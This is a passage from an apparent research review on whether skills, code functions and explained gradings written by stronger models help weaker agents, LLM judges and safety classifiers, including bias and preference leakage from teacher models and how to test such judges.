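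But experience can't be the whole explanation, because turning records into good instructions is evidently a separate ability. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had five models write skills from the same records, which came from the model that would use the skills. GPT-5.4 was the best of six models at spreadsheet tasks without a skill, yet the spreadsheet skills it wrote helped least, by 1.7 points on average. The skills written by the much smaller Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite helped most, by 5.9 points.

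*Work2Skill* (2026) is the clearest case of a stronger model writing better skills. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each wrote skills from screen recordings of people doing 64 office and everyday computer tasks. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Model doing the task | No skill | Qwen3.5-9B's skills | GPT-5.5's skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 | 34.1 | 36.7 |

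GPT-5.5's skills helped both models more than Qwen's did, but the difference was small for Qwen, which fully completed nine tasks with GPT-5.5's skills and eight with its own. The test used the same tasks as the recordings, so a skill could contain much of the solution. When the researchers changed details such as dates and destinations, Qwen still gained 8.5 points from its own skills, but they didn't test either model with the other's skills on the changed tasks.

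### Procedures turned into code

A student can't skip steps that a program carries out. In *SKILL-DISCO*, Guo, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to find patterns that recurred in successful runs and turn them into Python functions. One function visits each possible location, opens it if necessary, looks for an object and takes the object if it is there. The student only has to call the function by name.

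In the game ALFWorld, a library of five functions raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 54.5% to 98.5% and Qwen3.5-4B's from 61.2% to 91.0%. GPT-4o itself had little room to improve and went from 96.3% to 99.3%. Gains were much smaller on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. Qwen3.5-4B rose from 10.1% to 18.7% and Qwen3.5-9B from 21.2% to 23.9%, while GPT-4o-mini stayed at 18.0%. (The paper reports relative changes, so its "+85.3%" for Qwen3.5-4B is a gain of 8.6 points.) Websites are less predictable than the game, and 21.5% of function calls on WebArena caused errors, compared with none on ALFWorld.

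*SkillCraft* (2026) also reports good results with code. Four models each succeeded on all eight of the paper's difficult tasks when they used functions written by Claude.

These results fit the idea that weak models fail by omitting steps, but they don't establish it. When Guo and colleagues replaced the code with written descriptions, success fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%, but they tested this with GPT-4o, which hardly needed help on ALFWorld. The same comparison with a small Qwen model would be far more informative.

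### Why the results differ

| Work | Source of the skill | Check before use | Result compared with no skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues, original skills | Published skills | None on the weak agent | Worse in 6 of 8 cases |
| Tang and colleagues, stronger writers | Practice on the same benchmark | Writer's own score | Better in 25 of 26 |
| Ma and colleagues | Practice on the same benchmark | Writer's own score | No worse in 70% of 120 |
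| Guo and colleagues, models other than GPT-4o | GPT-4o's successes on the same benchmark | Code tested on separate tasks | Better in 9 of 10, unchanged in 1 |
| *Work2Skill*, exchanged skills | Recordings of the test tasks | Format only | Better in 2 of 2 |
| Huang and colleagues | User's own practice on the same benchmark | None | Better in 75% of 150 |

The most likely reason Lan and colleagues' original skills did poorly is that they were general guides, while all the other skills came from experience with the same kind of task. *SkillOpt* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to develop a skill on SpreadsheetBench that raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 9.4 points. Anthropic's general spreadsheet skill lowered the same model's score on that benchmark by 8.5 points. This comparison supports the explanation, but it is still an inference because the two experiments used different software and test tasks.

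How well a skill transfers probably also depends on the task. A household game has a few fixed procedures that a function can capture completely. A good approach to a maths problem doesn't depend on how well a model handles files, which may be why maths skills transferred so well. Spreadsheet skills mix knowledge of the task with ways of using the software that can suit one model and hinder another.

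### Gates that reject harmful skills

Several of these methods include a gate, a test that a skill must pass before an agent may use it. Ma and colleagues' gate runs the same verification tasks with and without the skill and counts two kinds of change. A repair is a task that the agent failed before and now passes, and a regression is the reverse. The net gain is

G = repairs − regressions

With nine repairs and four regressions, G is 5. The skill passes if G is at least the largest of three numbers: a fixed count, a set share of the verification tasks, and 1. Otherwise, the agent works without a skill. WikiSkill similarly undoes any edit that doesn't beat the best validation score so far, and SKILL-DISCO discards functions that still fail after several rewrites.

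Ma and colleagues also use these tests to choose among successive drafts, which don't reliably improve. By the eighth round, the latest draft was on average 3.1 points worse than using no skill, while the best draft so far was 8.1 points better. Selecting the best draft probably inflated the 8.1-point gain, and gains on new tasks averaged 5.3 points across eight models.

The gate seems to prevent harm. When a model used its own skill, results got worse in only 5 of 80 comparisons. On ALFWorld, they got worse in 2 of 16. Huang and colleagues, who had no gate, saw harm in 47% of cases on ALFWorld, but their models and writing methods also differed, so the gate may not explain the whole difference.

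However, a gate protects only the model it tests. When Ma and colleagues moved skills to other models, the share of harmful cases rose from about 6% to 30%. The second figure understates the harm, because the study counted any skill that had failed its writer's gate as a transfer with no effect.

Knowing how much of a skill's performance carries over to another model doesn't help much either. *SkillAdam* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini kept 81.3% of the score that GPT-5.5 had reached with the same skills, but this includes everything GPT-5.4-mini could do without them. A developer who wants to use a strong model's skill with a cheaper one needs to rerun the gate on the cheaper model and include some tasks it already gets right, since regressions can only show up on those tasks.

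## A stronger model's explained gradings as examples for a weaker judge

A gate needs a way to distinguish good results from bad ones. A script can check the cells of a spreadsheet, but not whether an essay is clear or a piece of advice is safe. Developers often use another language model, called a judge, to assess such qualities. Some judges score a single answer, for instance from 1 to 10, and others choose the better of two. A safety classifier is a judge that only labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe.

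A judge may have to read every message a service handles, so there is good reason to use a cheap one. With in-context teaching, a stronger model would grade a few examples and explain its verdicts, and the cheap judge's prompt would include the graded examples and explanations. The stronger model's verdicts are imperfect, though. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, but tended to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers.

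Some small judges need little help. In *SLMJury* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 agreed with the reference verdicts almost 90% of the time across eight benchmarks, without special training as a judge. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.9% on maths and only 58.7% on general reasoning, and examples have the most room to help where a judge is that weak.

### One graded exemplar

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
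| Question | Which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11? |
| Answer A | 0.11 is larger, because both numbers start with zero and 11 is more than 9. |
| Answer B | 0.9. |
| Verdict | B |
| Reason | 0.9 is the same as 0.90, which is more than 0.11. Answer A explains itself, but its result is wrong. |

The judge then gets a new question, how many minutes there are in 2.5 hours. Answer A is "150". Answer B is "2.5 hours is 2 hours and 50 minutes, which makes 170 minutes". A judge that follows the reason in the exemplar checks the result first and chooses A. If the exemplar had given only the verdict, the judge might have learned to choose B, or to choose the shorter answer.

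A safety classifier's prompt could include, as an example, the request "How do I kill a frozen program?", labelled safe because "kill" here means to close the program. The same reasoning would help the classifier judge a request to blow up a photo to poster size.

In each example, either people decide the verdict and the teacher only explains it, or the teacher does both. If the teacher does both, its preferences can affect the verdict as well as the explanation. An experimenter can discard wrong answers to a maths problem, but essays have no answer key unless people have graded them.

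### GPT-4o and its own gradings

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, included up to several hundred explained gradings in a judge's prompt. GPT-4o both wrote the ratings and reasons and served as the judge, so there was no stronger teacher. It rated Llama 3 70B's solutions to 200 grade-school math problems from GSM8K on a scale from 1 to 10.

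When GPT-4o rated solutions to the whole GSM8K test set twice without examples, nearly half of its ratings changed. Giving it explained gradings as examples made two rounds agree more often, and agreement rose with the number of examples until it levelled off at around 256.

The comparison prompt contained a few explained gradings and a growing number of questions and solutions with neither a reason nor a rating. Adding more of the ungraded examples hardly affected consistency. Because these examples lacked both ratings and reasons, the improvement from explained gradings could have come from the ratings, the reasons or both. A prompt with ratings alone would have separated their effects.

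Song and colleagues suggest that highly consistent ratings may be good enough, since fully accurate ones are hard to obtain. But examples could make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. If most of the example ratings are high, the judge may give high ratings more often, which alone would make two rounds of ratings agree more. GSM8K has known answers, so Song and colleagues could easily have checked whether wrong solutions got lower ratings, but they don't report this.

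Song and colleagues measured quality by having GPT-4o compare the gradings it wrote with examples to those it wrote without, and it preferred the ones written with examples. Because GPT-4o slightly favored certain letters, they swapped the labels A and B as well as the order of the two gradings, and the preference remained. However, GPT-4o wrote the examples, wrote the gradings and chose the winner, so it may just favor gradings that resemble its own.

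### The nearest tests of what reasons add

No one seems to have cleanly tested in-context teaching for judges by giving a weaker judge the same graded examples with and without a stronger model's reasons, but several experiments come close.

In *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity*, Winter and Lakhany (2026) used a party game in which players fill a blank in a sentence with the funnier of two cards. They collected 244 cases where GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 consistently preferred opposite cards, used 97 as examples and tested Claude on the other 147.

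| What Claude knew | Agreement with GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and chose its own favourite | 0.7 |
| That it should predict a judge's choice | 19.0 |
| That the judge was GPT-4o | 25.9 |
| 97 of GPT-4o's choices | 72.8 |
| The same choices with GPT-4o's reasons | 82.3 |

The last two rows differ only in the reasons, which corrected 24 of Claude's predictions and made 10 correct ones wrong, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024). But GPT-4o is the older model, and success here meant matching its taste rather than judging the cards correctly. The scores may also overstate how well Claude understood GPT-4o's sense of humour, because the two models disagreed in every case and Claude could have scored almost 100% by always choosing the card it liked less.

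Chu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, measured grading accuracy against human scores. GPT-4o-mini graded written answers by school pupils and teachers, using exemplars it had explained itself. The method looks for pairs of similar answers with different scores, and the model has to explain why each answer deserves, for example, a 1 and not a 0 or a 2. Replacing a fixed set of exemplars with this method raised accuracy from 74% to 92% in physics, from 69% to 80% in chemistry and from 59% to 71% on questions about teaching. The method changed both the choice of exemplars and the explanations, so the contribution of each is unknown.

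A third approach turns the teacher's reasoning into general instructions. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 rate stories, essays, translations and other texts 16 times each. For each text, they kept the reasoning from the first attempt that matched the human rating, then had a model condense the reasoning from many texts into grading guidelines. When four judges, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, used the guidelines, their average agreement with people rose from 0.316 to 0.361 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two raters put everything in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

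Matching the human rating is a weak check on the reasoning. On a five-point scale, a model that guessed at random would match at least once in 16 attempts with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.97

The guidelines helped anyway, though the judges were not clearly weaker than the teacher. Zhang and colleagues did isolate the effect of the reasoning in a training experiment. A small judge scored 0.197 before training, 0.191 after training on ratings alone and 0.281 after training on ratings with R1's reasoning. *ThinkGuard* (2025) also trains a smaller safety classifier on a stronger model's critiques. Training on explanations therefore seems useful, but we can't infer from this how much a few explanations help in a prompt. *No Need for Explanations* (2025) reports that models shown right and wrong answers did better at maths when the prompt left out explanations of the mistakes.

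### Other ways to help a cheap judge

Exemplars should also be compared with simpler kinds of help. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested several on small Qwen3 models choosing the better of two answers. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's percent accuracy, averaged over four categories and for safety alone, and how much computation it used relative to judging without help.

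| Help | Average | Safety | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 84.2 | 1.0 |
| Seven graded pairs without reasons | 83.6 | 91.7 | 8.2 |
| Written grading criteria | 84.0 | 95.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer to the same question | 85.3 | 90.0 | 1.4 |
| The judge's own reasoning before its verdict | 89.7 | 87.7 | 1.8 |

Letting the judge reason first produced more than twice the gain of seven exemplars with less than a quarter of the computation. Claude's answers also helped, but a developer would need a new one for every question. On safety, written criteria worked best, probably because what to allow is a policy decision that a judge can't work out through more reasoning. Explained exemplars could serve the same purpose if the explanations state the policy, but Jayarao and colleagues tested only exemplars without explanations.

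### A safety classifier that looks up explained examples

The closest design for safety classification is Meta's *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024). Llama-3-70B wrote a short explanation for each of about 7,000 prompts already labelled safe or unsafe. For every new prompt, a classifier built on the much smaller Llama-3-8B gets the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, with their explanations. Meta also trained the classifier on the larger model's reasoning, so the larger model influenced both the classifier's weights and its prompt.

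More examples helped on unfamiliar data. On one dataset, a score that is 1 for a perfect classifier rose from 0.303 with no examples to 0.677 with four and 0.721 with eight. Every example included an explanation, so it is unclear whether the labels alone would have helped as much.

Chen and colleagues then reversed all the labels in the collection and removed the explanations. The classifier now called 99.49% of the safe prompts unsafe, but changed only 12.29% of the unsafe prompts to safe. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. If other classifiers behave similarly, an overcautious teacher's mistakes would pass to the judge more easily than a lenient one's. Meta trained this classifier to rely on its examples, so ordinary judges may follow theirs less closely.

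### How a judge can learn its teacher's taste

Biased exemplars can affect any student, but they are a particular problem for a judge, whose whole task is to prefer one answer to another. Suppose the teacher grades two correct answers and chooses the longer one as "more thorough". The reason is true, so nobody checking the exemplar would object, but the same reason favours the longer answer to the question about 2.5 hours, which is wrong. The party game was designed to pass on one model's taste through explained choices, and it shows that another model can pick up that taste even when its own is the opposite. A judge of essays might similarly pick up its teacher's preference for lists, a confident tone or answers that resemble the teacher's own.

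If developers then measure how often the judge agrees with the teacher, this looks like progress. Suppose the teacher agrees with human labels on 80 of 100 pairs and wrongly prefers the longer answer on the other 20.

| Hypothetical result on 100 pairs | Judge alone | Judge with the teacher's exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the teacher | 76 | 95 |
| Agrees with people | 82 | 79 |

With only two possible verdicts, the judge is right if it agrees with the teacher when the teacher is right, or disagrees when the teacher is wrong:

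accuracy = P(agree, teacher right) + P(disagree, teacher wrong)

For example, before seeing the exemplars, a judge could grade 82 items correctly, made up of 69 that the teacher also graded correctly and 13 that the teacher got wrong. After seeing them, it could grade 79 correctly, with 77 in the first group and 2 in the second. The judge would have corrected eight of its own mistakes but would now repeat 11 of the teacher's that it used to avoid.

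Judges that used grading guidelines showed a similar pattern when they rated how engaging stories were. Guidelines based on the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reduced the judges' agreement with one another from 0.883 to 0.823 on a reliability scale, but their agreement with people rose from 0.303 to 0.391. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original guidelines had encouraged a bias the judges shared.

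Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is right. In *MedUPS* (2026), a DeepSeek judge marked 67.2% of 500 medical predictions correct, while GPT-5.6 marked 58.0% of the same 500 correct. No clinician had checked either judge's gradings.

### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide related evidence in *Preference Leakage*, though for models related through training data rather than exemplars. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained one copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 then each judged which of the two trained models gave better answers.

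Let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that the student of model i wins when model j is the judge. The average for that student is A = [W(i, i) + W(i, j)] / 2, and the favouritism of its own teacher is

[W(i, i) − A] / A

The preference leakage score is the mean of this value for the two students. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. The score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, but about zero with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

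The score was lower when the judge was only related to the teacher, at 8.9% for models from the same series and 2.8% for more distantly related models in the same family. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers. In a later test, having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style lowered the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that much of the preference comes from style.

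Li and colleagues also tried prompting the answering model with four of a teacher's answers as examples, without training it. The score was −2.7%, so there was no sign of favouritism. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary in-context teaching, but the judge saw no examples. No one has yet tested whether explained gradings would make a judge favour its teacher's style.

### Testing a judge that has a teacher

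The test needs human labels that the teacher did not see when writing reasons or choosing exemplars. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judgements about human rights, hides both the human labels and the other judges' verdicts from each judge. Where an exact check exists, it can replace human labels. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) used one to test judges of explanations for denied requests. When asked whether the reasons were true, three judges approved 84% to 89% of the explanations, good and bad alike. The exact check showed that, when asked whether acting on an explanation would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna separated good explanations from bad almost perfectly, while Qwen3.8-27B still did poorly.

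Each pair should appear in both orders, as in Jayarao and colleagues' tests. Without reasoning, their 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict only 83% of the time when the order of the pair was swapped. The order of the examples matters too. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), very good or very bad example essays pulled the grades towards those of the most recent examples. A fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay worked better.

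The answers should come from models unrelated to the teacher or the judge, with a separate group from the teacher's own family to test for favouritism. Li and colleagues' measure of error bias suits this well:

P(judge prefers the teacher's family | people prefer the other answer) − P(judge prefers the other answer | people prefer the teacher's family)

A value near zero means the judge's mistakes favour neither side. Comparing the value with and without the teacher's exemplars would show whether the exemplars had taught the judge to favour the teacher.

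Isolating the effect of the stronger model's explanations requires two baselines, one with the same verdicts and no explanations, and one with the same verdicts and the judge's own explanations. It also requires more than one set of examples. In *SMARTER* (2025), GPT-5-chat sorted hateful posts into six types with 16 examples in its prompt, and its score ranged from 0.29 to 0.51 across three random seeds. The test set must also be large, since reliably detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80% takes about 1,100 pairs per condition. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) gave judges a legal expert's explanations as examples but had only 30 documents, too few to measure agreement with the expert reliably.
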